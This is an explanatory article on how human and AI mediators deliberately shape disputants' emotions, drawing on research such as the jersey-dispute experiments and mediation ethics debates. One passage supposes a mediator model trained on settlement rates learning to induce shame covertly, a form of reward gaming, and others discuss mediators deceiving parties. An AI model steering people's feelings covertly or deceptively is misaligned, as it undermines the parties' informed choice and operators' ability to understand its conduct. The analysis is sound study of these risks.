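# Deliberate Changes to Parties' Emotions by AI Mediators in Negotiation and Conflict

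## How a mediator, human or machine, can change what the parties feel

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in conflict reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. An AI mediator is a system, usually a language model, that fills the mediator's role in the conversation or does some of the mediator's work. Both human and AI mediators affect what the parties feel, often deliberately, by calming anger, encouraging sympathy or letting people voice grievances. Mediators, philosophers and regulators disagree about when a machine may do this on purpose.

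### The jersey dispute

Several recent experiments use the same fictional dispute over a basketball jersey. In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) designed it to provoke strong emotions and had thousands of people from over 75 countries act it out by text chat.

The buyer has paid $75 for a replica of a Kobe Bryant championship jersey as a present for a terminally ill nephew, but receives the jersey of a player the buyer has never heard of. The seller says that the website promised a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, not any particular player's, and that all sales are final. The buyer checks the website again and finds that Bryant's name is gone. The buyer concludes that the seller is lying and posts a review to warn other customers.

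The person playing the seller reads a different story, in which the website clearly said that the jersey was for no specific player, the parcel went out promptly, and two weeks later the buyer, who had already had trouble with another seller, demanded a refund. To the seller, this looks like an attempt to extort a lower price. In their reviews, the buyer calls the seller a liar and a crook, and the seller uses the words "slanderer" and "fraud" about the buyer. Both have near-spotless reputations to lose. Because each participant has read only one version of events, each can honestly believe that the other is lying.

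The buyer and seller negotiate four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who, if anyone, apologises. Before the chat starts, each participant divides 100 points among the issues to show how much each one matters. A buyer who cares only about the refund and a seller who cares only about the buyer's review could both get everything they want, but such pairs often don't reach that agreement. In one chat that Hale and colleagues reproduce, the seller offers to take down both reviews and end the dispute there. The buyer replies with an insult, the seller answers "liar and a thief", and the chat ends without agreement.

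This is a dispute in the strict sense, a conflict over a claim that one side makes and the other rejects. Hale and colleagues contrast disputes with deal-making, where people bargain over something new and a customer who dislikes one car dealer can go to another. In a dispute, the relationship has already gone wrong, and the buyer can't switch to another seller. Research on deal-making finds that an angry negotiator tends to win concessions, but in disputes anger tends to provoke anger in return and make both sides less willing to compromise. A mediator in a dispute therefore has to decide how to handle the parties' feelings, even if the decision is to leave those feelings alone.

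### What a mediator does and may not do

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, define a mediator's role as helping the parties to communicate, understand each other's perspectives and look for solutions. The mediator may not take sides or knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and must respect self-determination, the principle that each party decides freely, without coercion and with adequate information. Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator "has no authority to issue a decision", according to the drafters' notes to the American model law on mediation, published by the Maine Legislature.

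Mediators lack authority, so they rely on trust, persuasion and the way they run the conversation. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals, most of them in the United States, about how they do this. One, who handles small claims and workplace conflicts, aims to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer", setting the mood of the room rather than reflecting it. Another keeps a very calm posture to avoid provoking the parties further. Both are ordinary descriptions of the job, and both involve influencing the parties' emotions.

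Thirteen of the 21 mentioned the caucus, a private conversation between the mediator and one party. In a caucus, people will say things they would not say in front of an opponent they distrust, and the mediator can ask awkward questions, such as whether a party could really pay the sum on offer. The seller of the jersey might concede there that the website was ambiguous. The Model Standards forbid the mediator to pass on what a party says in private unless that party consents. Privacy also prevents each side from seeing how the mediator influences the other. A mediator could soften the seller by talking about the dying nephew, then soothe the buyer by talking about the seller's regret, and neither would know what the other had been told.

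One chat from a later experiment shows that feelings can prevent a settlement even when the parties agree about the money. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play the seller in a dispute with a language model playing the buyer. A human mediator asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed at once to a full refund, but wanted the review removed and an apology. The buyer accepted the return but refused to apologise unless the seller admitted the mistake. The seller then said that customers like this were not worth negotiating with, and the buyer walked away.

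### Recognising an emotion and changing it

Five activities tend to run together in talk of "emotionally intelligent" machines, and only some of them act on the party at all.

Recognising an emotion means judging what someone feels, for example by taking the buyer's capital letters as a sign of anger. The buyer need not notice. Displaying an emotion means expressing one, whether or not the mediator feels it, as when a mediator writes "I'm sorry to hear about your nephew". Making room for expression means letting a party say what they feel and be heard. For example, the mediator asks the buyer what it was like to open the parcel, and asks the seller to wait. Helping someone regulate an emotion means supporting a person who wants to control it. Emotion induction means acting to cause, strengthen or weaken an emotion in someone else, which includes calming people down as well as stirring them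 up.

The categories overlap in practice. A display of sympathy usually affects the person who reads it, and a mediator may invite the buyer to vent in the hope that the anger will pass. Induction differs from the others in its aim. For example, a mediator might pause the chat for ten minutes. If the buyer has typed "give me a minute, I'm too angry to think", the pause is help with regulation, because the buyer wants to cool down. If the buyer is content to be angry and the mediator pauses the chat because angry buyers tend to walk away, the pause is induction, though the transcript might look nearly the same.

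Affective computing is the field that builds systems to recognise, simulate or influence human emotion, and a single product can move from one of these activities to another. A mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues wanted a "tone-meter" that would detect an angry message between separated parents and rewrite it to be brief, informative, friendly and firm. Detecting the anger is recognition, but rewriting the message changes what the other parent reads and so probably how that parent feels.

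### The working cycle of an AI mediator

An AI mediator in a text chat repeatedly reads the messages, infers the state of the parties, decides whether to step in, chooses a move, writes it and observes what happens next. Hale and Gratch built a system that performs all these steps for the jersey dispute. Other researchers have studied single steps more closely.

After each message from the buyer or seller, the model receives the whole conversation so far. Hale and Gratch's mediator also had both sides' point allocations, which showed from the start how much the seller cared about the review. An ordinary mediator has to find this out by asking. The New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai offers an AI mediator called Adri for real disputes. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), Adri first questions each party in a separate chat, then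 drafts a summary for that party to correct before the other side sees it.

A mediator can infer the parties' emotional state as an explicit step or as part of a broader judgment. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues made it an explicit step when they analysed their recorded disputes. For each message, they had a language model divide a total score of one among joy, anger, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and "neutral". In the worked examples they gave it, a threat to report the seller to the authorities scores as pure anger, while a conciliatory plea that mentions the nephew scores 0.6 for compassion and 0.4 for fear. The anger scores correlated at 0.55 with participants' self-reported frustration, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They are a fair but limited guide, because they measure emotion in the wording and would miss the anger of a seller who writes politely.

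In Hale and Gratch's live mediator, a small, fast model read the chat and rated the need for an intervention from one to ten, with no separate score for emotion. Any rating above seven triggered a larger model to write a message. The instructions listed five reasons to step in: the conversation has turned heated, the parties are deadlocked, they misunderstand each other, one of them demands the impossible, or one of them asks for help. The cut-off of seven came from earlier work on recorded disputes, where it produced more interventions in the chats that ended without agreement. The cut-off is a policy about emotion as well as a technical setting, because lowering it makes the mediator step in at the first sign of irritation, while raising it lets the quarrel run longer.

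Choosing a move and wording it are separate skills, and Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in *Robots in the Middle*. They wrote 50 short disputes and asked both a language model and human annotators to choose from 13 moves in a guide by Canada's Department of Justice. Some of the moves address feelings directly, such as letting the parties know that their concerns are understood, promoting a productive level of emotional expression, suggesting a break, and shifting the focus from past to future. Others, such as narrowing the issues, affect feelings indirectly if at all. Judges who did not know who had made each selection preferred the model's in 22 cases and the human one in 19, with no preference in 9.

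Promoting productive emotional expression was the humans' second most frequent choice, but it was not among the model's top three, which were helping the parties understand each other's views, encouraging them to exchange information and helping them weigh their alternatives to settlement. The result doesn't show which approach is better, because none of the annotators or judges had experience as a mediator, and a model can favour options simply because they come early in a list. It does suggest that a model left to choose has something like a default policy on emotion without anyone having written one.

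A mediator can also change what the parties feel through the message itself. In one case, Hale and Gratch's mediator offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would remove or update the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own cost for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. The message doesn't mention feelings. But on a standard coding scheme for negotiation talk, the average AI message in this experiment fitted about three categories, compared with one for the human mediators' messages. The same message may acknowledge the buyer's complaint and propose a trade, which makes it hard to tell which of the two calmed the buyer.

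To measure the mediator's effect, Hale and Gratch compared the emotion in the seller's messages directly before and after each intervention. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played all the parties in complex business and policy negotiations, measured agreement instead. The researchers scored how far the parties agreed at each turn, fitted one straight line to the five turns before an intervention and another to the five turns after it, and counted the change in slope as the mediator's effect. Their framework treats negative emotion as one of four kinds of obstacle that a good mediator should address. The choice of measure matters a good deal if developers use it to improve a system, because a mediator tuned to emotion would get better at producing calm messages, while one tuned to agreement would get better at producing agreement, calming people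 or shaming them wherever that helped.

### The means of influence

The same few techniques turn up in human and machine mediation. The lines in the table are invented ones for the jersey dispute.

| Means | How it can change a feeling | A line from the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and pauses | Anger has time to fade before the next reply | "Let's stop for ten minutes before either of you answers that." |
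| Validation | A party who feels heard has less need to insist | "You were looking forward to giving your nephew this present. I can see why you're upset." |
| Reframing | The same point, in other words, sounds less like an attack | "The buyer remembers the website differently and wants to know whether it changed." |
| Selective summary | What the mediator leaves out drops from view | "So the jersey goes back, the refund goes out, and both reviews come down." |
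| Appeals to guilt or sympathy | Attention moves to someone's suffering, or to a party's part in it | "Seller, think for a moment about the nephew who was waiting for this." |
| Tone and voice | A calm manner tends to spread | (slowly, in a low voice) "One thing at a time. First the refund." |

Validation is easy to get wrong. "The seller sent you the wrong jersey, so of course you're upset" would comfort the buyer, but it would also decide the main factual question against the seller. The version in the table acknowledges the disappointment without saying whose fault it was. Reframing has a similar limit. A mediator can take the accusation of lying out of the buyer's complaint, but the buyer still thinks the seller lied. A seller who reads only the gentle version may not realise how serious the charge is.

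Five of the 21 mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' study described "looping", in which the mediator summarises what a party has said and reflects it back to them. The speaker can correct that summary on the spot, but when a summary goes to the other side, the reader can't tell what is missing. The summary in the table leaves out the demand for an apology, the point at which the real chat broke down.

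Adri has a feature of this sort, which tones down hostile language in a party's draft offer and keeps the factual content. Renee Jackson, the company's founder, told LawNext that a user can "literally rage type" and the system will "take the emotion out of it". The writer can vent at a machine and the reader is spared the insult, but the reader also loses information about how angry the other side is.

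Text-based systems differ most from a person in a room in how they can use tone. Hale and Gratch's mediator could convey tone only through its choice of words. A system that spoke aloud could also vary pace, pitch and volume, which listeners find harder to notice and quote back than word choice.

### Three ways for a change of emotion to be deliberate

A deliberate change by a human mediator is, fairly plainly, one the mediator intended, but the intention behind a machine mediator's change can lie in any of three places.

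The operator may instruct an AI mediator to change what the parties feel. Jackson said in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that "we're kind of dialing the temperature down as far as emotion is concerned", because negotiations stall when someone digs in. The company scores every user's input and every proposal Adri generates against its own rubrics for abusive language and proposal quality. In this case, a person has chosen the emotional aim and can explain or defend it.

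The system may also choose to change a party's emotions as a means to settlement. Suppose the instructions ask only for a voluntary agreement, and the model detects that the buyer is furious and generates a soothing message because calmer buyers settle more often. Hale and Gratch's design comes close to this. Their instructions list a heated conversation as a reason to step in, but the stated goal is to help the parties resolve the dispute, and nothing in the list tells the mediator to lower anyone's anger. The operator can therefore truthfully say that nobody ordered the mediator to do so. Identifying the system's aim would require studying what it does when reducing anger isn't the best way to reach agreement, for instance when a guilty buyer would settle faster than a calm one.

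Training may also reward an emotional change that nobody stated as a goal. Developers adjust a model towards whatever earns a high score, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues point to the general risk that a capable system can earn a high score in ways that damage the values behind it. In a hypothetical case, if a developer trained a mediator on the rate of settlement, and parties who felt slightly ashamed settled more, the model could learn to induce slight shame. No instruction would mention this, and the model might produce no reasoning about it either. A milder case may already be visible in Tan and colleagues' results. They suspect that their model's messages scored well partly because of its general tone, with frequent phrases such as "I completely understand". That tone most likely comes from the model's general training, in which human raters reward answers they like. Such a habit is hardly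 deliberate at first, but it becomes a choice once an operator notices it, sees that it helps, and keeps it.

An investigator could read an instruction, but would have to compare many conversations to detect a habit from training. Some changes of emotion are deliberate in none of these ways. If the buyer gets the refund and stops being angry, the calm is a by-product of the mediator solving the problem behind the anger.

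### What AI does in real disputes now

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch that places AI in front of a negotiator as an agent, beside one as a coach, behind a team as support, or between the parties as a mediator. According to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, most current AI mediation tools assist a trained human mediator by searching and summarising documents, suggesting questions about the parties' interests, or proposing offers.

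The same article describes a dispute mediated by Myer Sankary, in which a landlord asked for $550,000 and a guarantor refused to go above $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they could not settle. They went back to bargaining rather than leave the matter to a chatbot, and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000. Although the chatbot never addressed the parties, it changed how they felt about continuing to negotiate.

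Other uses of AI have less to do with the parties' feelings. The American Arbitration Association (2026) offers a tool that drafts parties' agreements to mediate. It also has an AI arbitrator, which AAA-ICDR (2025) opened to construction cases argued entirely on documents. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, the AI arbitrator produces a decision, which a human then reviews.

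Adri comes closest to a machine acting as the mediator. It costs $299 per case, and Jackson recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000, a limit many times the value of the jersey. Adri makes the first proposal, and the parties then vote on up to 15 proposals over seven days. Each side sees how the other voted, but the reasons a party gives Adri stay private, much as in a caucus. The first version ran with no human involved. Many testers said they would be more comfortable with a person involved, so the company now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose staff can read everything, including the private feedback, and step in. Its pilot programmes have only begun to produce data from real cases.

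AI mediators that intervene between angry messages in a live dispute are still mostly used in research. Hale and Gratch tested theirs on paid role-players who faced an artificial buyer. In Liu and colleagues' negotiations, every party was a language model. Tan and colleagues used disputes that were four messages long and had no live participants to calm.

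## The case for calming the parties as part of the mediator's job

Many mediators regard calming people down as an ordinary part of their work. Hoffman and Wolman (2013), in *The Psychology of Mediation*, describe a divorce in which the couple fought over income, assets and children. Wolman interrupted a bitter exchange to ask them to focus on the problem instead of each other. The husband cut in, "Buddy, you don't get it. She is the problem!" Hoffman and Wolman conclude that a mediator who deals only with the parties' interests will often fail, because furious people don't reliably pursue their interests. On this view, people go to a mediator because they want an agreement and can't reach one alone, so if anger is stopping them, reducing it is the help they came for.

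The case for calming the parties rests on two claims. One is that anger keeps people from reaching agreements both sides would prefer. The other is that mediators can't avoid affecting the parties' feelings, so they should do it carefully.

### How anger stops a settlement

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the jersey chats, which shows the process. The buyer asks for a refund. The seller offers $50 if the jersey comes back, proposes that both drop their reviews, and wants an apology. The buyer agrees to return the jersey and drop the reviews, but wants the full $75 and won't apologise, so they still disagree about $25 and the apology.

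Then they start arguing about the website. The seller denies ever having had a Bryant jersey, and the buyer claims to have a screenshot. "Now you are lying," the seller writes. The buyer threatens to post the screenshot, the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer threatens to go to the Attorney General. The seller walks away, and neither has made a new offer since the opening terms.

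Defenders of calming the parties say failures like this one happen in steps. Anger provokes anger, so an accusation gets a threat in return. Positions harden, because paying the last $25 would now look like admitting to the lie. The parties stop sharing information, and nobody asks how much the apology matters to the seller or what wording the buyer would accept. So they miss a trade that might have suited both, such as a full refund in exchange for a sentence of regret that admits no fault.

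Rakshit and colleagues found signs of the same pattern across 2,025 of these chats. About 19% ended in impasse, meaning without agreement, compared with 3% in an earlier collection of deal-making chats. The impasse rate was 33% among the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6% among those with the least. This gap probably overstates the effect of emotion, because people filled in the questionnaire after the chat and failing to reach agreement is itself frustrating.

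The emotion scores for each message are more informative because the messages were sent before the outcome. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the chat later succeeded. In the chats that failed, sellers responded angrily and both sides got angrier, while in the chats that succeeded, sellers stayed fairly calm and the buyers' anger faded. Sellers in the successful chats also showed more compassion from the start, and buyers returned it. The successful and failed chats diverged almost immediately after the first round, which suggests that a mediator who waits for open hostility may step in late.

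Evidence for the first step of the argument also comes from real disputes. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) studied 355 eBay disputes handled by SquareTrade, an online mediation company. The person complaining wrote an opening statement, and the other side read it and responded before a mediator got involved. The researchers measured the percentage of angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed", in each side's comments.

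Angry complaints tended to get angry replies (a correlation of 0.49) and were weakly associated with fewer settlements (−0.11). In the researchers' statistical model, angry complaints made settlement less likely by provoking angry replies. They did not significantly reduce the other side's willingness to suggest or accept a solution, although the argument about hardening positions predicts that they would. Only about 4% of those complaining and 15% of those responding showed such willingness, so the study may have been poorly suited to detecting a drop.

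Friedman and colleagues suggest that dispute websites might withhold the opening comments from the other party, or have a mediator filter them first. Adri's feature for toning down a hostile draft rests on similar reasoning. In a later study of eBay disputes, *Sticks and Stones* (2007), Brett and colleagues found that settlement was less likely when people expressed negative emotion or gave commands, and more likely when they explained what had caused the problem.

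These studies show what happens when people are angry, but they don't directly show what happens when a mediator calms them. The hardest disputes may produce both more anger and fewer settlements, in which case calming the parties would not remove the real obstacle. *Getting to the Heart of Conflict*, a study of conflict within teams, provides some evidence about calming people. It reports that acknowledging emotion made negative expression less intense and improved conflict resolution. Other researchers have tested the causal claim by deliberately changing people's emotions.

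### What mood does to joint gains

Joint gains are the total value of an agreement to both parties, measured by how much each said the issues mattered. Suppose the buyer gives 70 of 100 points to the refund and 30 to avoiding an apology, while the seller gives 30 to keeping the money and 70 to getting the apology. If they split both issues evenly, with half the money refunded and a partial apology, each gets 50 points. If the seller pays in full and the buyer apologises properly, each gets 70. To find the second deal, they have to learn that their priorities differ, and people who are trading insults rarely ask what matters most to the other side.

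*The Influence of Anger and Compassion on Negotiation Performance* (Allred, Mallozzi and colleagues, 1997) reports a simulated negotiation that manipulated how much anger and compassion negotiators felt toward each other. Those with high anger and low compassion cared less about the other side's interests, achieved lower joint gains and were less willing to work together again. They also did not get more for themselves, according to *Conflict Management*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation.

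Carnevale and Isen (1986), in *The influence of positive affect and visual access*, studied how a good mood and being able to see the other person affected negotiators' ability to find deals that served both sides. The good mood increased joint gains and reduced contentious tactics. This may be because a good mood makes thinking more flexible, creative and thorough in most circumstances, as Isen later argued in a review, *An Influence of Positive Affect on Decision Making in Complex Situations* (2001). Negotiators need some flexibility to notice possible trades, such as a refund for an apology.

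A pleasant mood in a bargaining exercise is very different from how a seller feels after being called a crook. In *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* (2013), Halperin and colleagues studied a harder case, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They trained some Israelis in reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by reinterpreting the event that caused it. Trained participants became more supportive of conciliatory policies towards Palestinians than untrained ones.

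This supports the defenders' case, because it suggests that people can feel less anger even in a bitter conflict and that this may soften their views. But the researchers measured attitudes rather than agreements. Participants also learned a technique and applied it to their own feelings, which is closer to getting help with regulating emotions than to having a mediator quietly choose soothing words. An AI mediator could openly offer the jersey buyer the same kind of help, for example by asking how a neutral friend would explain the seller's behaviour.

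### When anger wins concessions

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from deal-making. Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, had 128 students in Amsterdam sell a consignment of mobile phones to a simulated buyer, negotiating the price, warranty and service contract over six rounds. After three of the rounds, the students saw a message that supposedly revealed the buyer's private intentions. Some read "this offer makes me really angry", some read that the buyer was happy with the offer, and some read a message that expressed no emotion. The buyer, a computer program, made the same offers in all three conditions.

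| Buyer's messages | Points the seller conceded | Seller's own anger (1–5) | Seller's impression of the buyer (1–5, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 210 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
| No emotion | 173 | 2.48 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 122 | 1.95 | 3.55 |

The students conceded most to the angry buyer, even though they disliked that buyer most. Van Kleef's explanation is that they took the anger to mean the buyer was close to walking away, so they conceded more to save the deal. If the same held in the jersey dispute, a mediator who calmed the buyer would take away some of the buyer's bargaining power. The seller might read a calm message about the refund as a sign that the buyer would accept $50.

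Defenders can reply that the phone sale lacked most of what makes disputes escalate. The buyer's anger concerned an offer, the students couldn't answer it with insults, and nobody had accused them of anything. *Anger in social conflict* (Van Kleef, van Dijk and colleagues, 2007), a review of the experiments, shows that these differences matter. In one experiment, Steinel and colleagues changed "this offer makes me really angry" to "this person makes me really angry". The effect reversed, and people conceded less to the angry opponent than to the happy one. In other experiments, anger had no effect on negotiators who had good alternatives to a deal, and it backfired with powerful negotiators who thought it unjustified. The jersey seller, who has read that the website was clear, will think from the first message that the buyer's anger is unjustified.

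Even when anger works, it damages goodwill. Rice Business describes an experiment in which negotiators came to feel negatively about a counterpart who claimed to be only "the slightest bit upset", and felt markedly worse about one who expressed stronger anger. This matters more for separated parents, or a landlord and a tenant, who have to deal with each other again, than for a phone seller who can forget the buyer afterwards.

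Still, defenders of calming have to accept an exception in the eBay data: an angry complaint did not lower the chance of settlement when the person responding already had a bad reputation. Friedman and colleagues think such people had more to lose from another bad rating, though they admit that these people may have known they were partly to blame. In either case, a mediator who always softens the complaint would sometimes weaken a customer with a good case against a trader with a poor record, without gaining any extra settlements. Friedman and colleagues conclude that mediators may not always need to control outbursts.

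The target of a negotiator's anger may matter more than its strength. The article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes a study by Nicholas Anderson and Margaret Neale, who made one negotiator in each pair angry. Half of the angry negotiators were sure that their counterpart had angered them on purpose, and half were unsure. The unsure ones created more joint value than people who weren't angry, while those who were sure created less. Neale's explanation is that uncertainty makes an angry person look harder for information.

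This gives a mediator reason to try to reduce a party's certainty while leaving some of the anger. The mediator might ask the buyer, "Could the page have changed after you ordered, without anyone meaning to mislead you?" The buyer can keep the complaint and has something to find out. The mediator is still deliberately trying to change what the buyer feels, but is doing so with a question to which the buyer can answer no.

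### Every move has an effect

A mediator who finds the evidence inconclusive still has to respond when the buyer types "liar". Greg Bond, a mediator writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Mediator = Manipulator?* (2019), argues that there is no neutral option and that "Mediators are manipulators, and master mediators are master manipulators." Bond's examples are routine, such as suggesting a caucus, asking what a party will do without a deal, or leaving an unhelpful point out of a summary. Bond also admits to sitting between the clients and the door to make it a little harder for them to walk out.

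Kindness can also be a deliberate attempt to change parties' emotions. Bond listens actively and invites people to describe how they felt, expecting this to improve the outcome, and calls that "pretty presumptuous". Withholding empathy is a choice about emotions too, as when a mediator responds to the buyer's fury with "let's turn to the refund". A mediator's job is to change how the parties see each other, whereas a judge can listen and apply the law without trying to do so.

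This shows that influence is unavoidable, but not that all influence is acceptable. Bond was responding to another mediator, Rick Weiler, who had drawn on research suggesting that hostile mediators can increase people's motivation and ability to resolve a conflict. If only settlement mattered, the reasoning that supports soothing the parties would also support insulting them whenever that worked. Bond found the idea "rather repulsive" and refuses to measure success by settlement rates. The case for calming the parties therefore needs a standard besides whether they settle.

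Bond puts this standard into practice by telling clients, and reminding them during the mediation, that they can ask for an explanation of any question or suggestion, resist it, or refuse it and ask for something else. Bond also tries to stay aware of each move and drop it if it isn't working. Bond acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that getting people to agree to be manipulated is itself a way of manipulating them. An AI mediator adds another difficulty because, if its soothing tone is a habit from training, it may have no reason to offer a party who asks why it uses that tone.

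Hoffman and Wolman also rely on openness. They suggest that mediators stress being "flexible" and "open-minded" in their opening statement, in the hope that the words will prime the parties, meaning influence them without their noticing. To the objection that this is manipulative, they answer that the mediator is just being transparent about favouring a settlement if one would serve the parties. That answer is persuasive for a speech that everyone hears and can object to. It's less persuasive for another of their examples, a group of mediators who named their conference rooms after peacemakers such as Mandela and Gandhi to encourage productive talks, because parties can see the names without knowing that the names are meant to influence them.

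Robert Benjamin goes further and defends some outright deception. In a 1995 article, he compared the mediator to the trickster, a figure in folklore who gets results by cunning. *Defining the Ethical Limits of Acceptable Deception in Mediation* (Cooley, 2004) quotes his account of the "noble lie", a deception meant to "shift and reconfigure the thinking of disputing parties" and help them cooperate. A mediator who works this way treats the parties' emotions as another thing that has to change before they can make progress. James Coben, a law professor, has attacked this way of defending mediators.

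Cooley examines how far such a defence can go, starting from the idea that mediation with private sessions depends on deception the parties have agreed to. If the seller admits in a caucus that the website was ambiguous, the mediator can keep the secret and still tell the buyer, without explaining why, that it would be worth asking for the full refund again. Cooley counts hiding something true as deception, so the mediator has deceived the buyer, but the buyer accepted that risk by agreeing to private sessions.

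Cooley then sets four tests for any rule about truthfulness. The rule must fit the nature and purpose of mediation, and it must not seriously obstruct the means of reaching a settlement. It must also be clear, reasonable and fair, and everyone it covers must be able to obey it. Cooley would rather ban specific kinds of untruth than use vague phrases such as "false statement of material fact", but does not list them. Cooley also warns that messages get distorted as they pass through a third person, and that mediators tend to embellish them. For this reason, Cooley considers demanding more truthfulness in mediation than in negotiation, but doubts that anyone could define or enforce the difference.

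The four tests are mostly about keeping mediation workable and give little help in deciding when a party has been wronged. The agreement to keep secrets is also limited, since a buyer can accept that the mediator will withhold things without accepting that the mediator will make things up. If the mediator tells the buyer "the seller feels terrible about this" when the seller has expressed no regret, the buyer's anger may well fade because of something that didn't happen. The Model Standards' ban on misrepresenting material facts, adopted after Cooley's article, probably covers this, since an apology is one of the things in dispute. The ban still allows a good deal of tact and selective emphasis, but not Benjamin's noble lie if it concerns a material fact.

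### What the calmed party may lose

Even when a mediator changes a party's emotions honestly, the change can cost that party money. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein found that sadness led people to accept lower prices when selling and to pay more when buying. A mediator who asks the jersey seller to think about the dying nephew may be using the same effect. The seller might give up more money even though nothing about the website, the order or the sales policy has changed.

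Cheerfulness can also impair a party's judgment. Forgas and East, in *On Being Happy and Gullible* (2008), found that people in a good mood were more trusting of others' denials, while those in a sad mood were better at detecting deception. The buyer has to judge whether the seller secretly edited the website, and a mediator who has just put the buyer in a good mood may have made that judgment worse.

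The defenders' best reply is that the angry buyer isn't a clear-headed judge either. Van Kleef and colleagues describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In a study by Pillutla and Murnighan, the anger people felt at an unfair offer predicted rejection better than the unfairness itself did. People who rejected offers gave up money, and anger strongly influenced that choice, though rejecting a bad offer can also be a matter of principle. Friedman and colleagues also cite evidence from Allred's experiment that angry negotiators judge less accurately what the other side wants.

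People may also lie more to someone who is angry. In another experiment in the review, Van Dijk and colleagues had participants divide chips that were worth twice as much to them as to the other player, who didn't know this. Participants could tell the truth or claim that the chips were worth the same to both. They were more likely to lie to an angry player than to a happy one, and then often offered an equal split, which looked fair but gave them twice the value. So although the furious buyer may be harder to fool, the seller may also be more likely to lie.

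Anderson and Thompson (2004), in *Affect from Top Down*, found that the more positive the powerful negotiator in a pair tended to be, the more the two trusted each other and the higher their joint gains. The cheerful negotiators did not end up with a smaller share. This is somewhat reassuring, but these negotiators were cheerful by temperament and held the stronger position. The finding may not apply to a customer with a small claim who is calmed by a system that the seller's company pays for.

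The reply refutes the idea that leaving people angry leaves their judgment intact, but it gives much weaker support for replacing anger with whatever emotion produces a settlement. Van Kleef and colleagues report an experiment by Knapp and Clark in which people fished from a shared stock that ran out if everyone took too much. People made to feel sad took more than those in a neutral or happy mood, as did people made to feel angry. Making the seller sad about the nephew might therefore produce a refund in one case but make the seller more selfish in another.

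Joint gains are a total, so they can also rise when one side loses. If the buyer and seller would each get 50 points without the mediator, and the calmer conversation gives the seller 80 and the buyer 40, joint gains rise by 20 but the buyer is worse off. Anyone who defends calming as a service to both parties has to look at each party's result as well as the total.

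## The case for influence that is open and serves the parties' own choice

In 2000 James Coben, a law professor who also mediates, accused mediators of routinely manipulating and deceiving people into settlements while claiming to serve their self-determination. His essay, *Mediation's Dirty Little Secret*, is one of the readings in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), which a federal court in New York and Columbia Law School used for an ethics seminar. Coben's examples come from employment cases. A worker demands $100,000, and the mediator tells the employer that the worker wants "substantial compensation". Early in the day the mediator exaggerates the progress of the talks to keep people from giving up. When a deal is close, the mediator warns of deadlock to frighten someone into making the last concession.

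Part of Coben's complaint was that experienced clients expect these tactics, while someone in a first mediation has no reason to doubt the mediator's optimism or gloom. Coben didn't reject all influence on feelings, and later developed a standard for it with Lela Love, another law professor who mediates. *Trick or Treat* (Coben and Love, 2010) argued that a mediator may influence people in ways that help them reach their own decision and that wouldn't look like trickery if they found out.

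### What self-determination requires

The Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution begin with self-determination and call for "free and informed choices" about the process as well as the outcome. Suppose the jersey seller agrees to a full refund, knowing exactly what it will cost, but doesn't know that the mediator brought up the dying nephew three times to make the seller feel guilty. The seller has made an informed choice about the outcome but had no chance to make one about the process.

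The standards also bar mediators from undermining a party's self-determination to raise their settlement rate, serve their ego, or earn bigger fees, or because of pressure from a court or a company that provides mediation. A company that tuned an AI mediator to settle as many cases as possible would create that kind of pressure.

The standards don't tell a mediator how far to go in influencing parties' feelings. They acknowledge that a mediator can't personally guarantee that anyone has chosen freely, and they never mention anger, guilt or fear. They have the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts them. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* (2026), a joint committee of the three organisations is now reviewing them.

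### Coben and Love's two questions

Coben and Love use both common meanings of "manipulate", which are handling something skilfully and managing someone by unfair contrivance. They want mediators to be skilful, and would criticise one who failed to explain the process, protect each side's chance to speak, or get the talks moving after a setback, even though doing these things affects the bargaining. They ask two questions about any move to detect the unfair kind of manipulation.

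A mediator's move can be judged by whether it supports the parties' self-determination and whether it is consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process. It supports self-determination if it helps a party understand what is at stake, what the other side is saying, what the options are, or how a proposal relates to the party's own interests. Integrity excludes lying and anything devious. Secrecy also counts against a move's integrity, as does an unequal effect on newcomers and repeat players, such as large firms that mediate often and know the usual techniques.

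A mediator who locks the parties in a room, denies them food until they give in, or berates them for their stupidity may get a signed agreement, but hasn't helped anyone think. These moves plainly fail the two questions, which therefore explain what is wrong with hostile mediation even when it produces a settlement.

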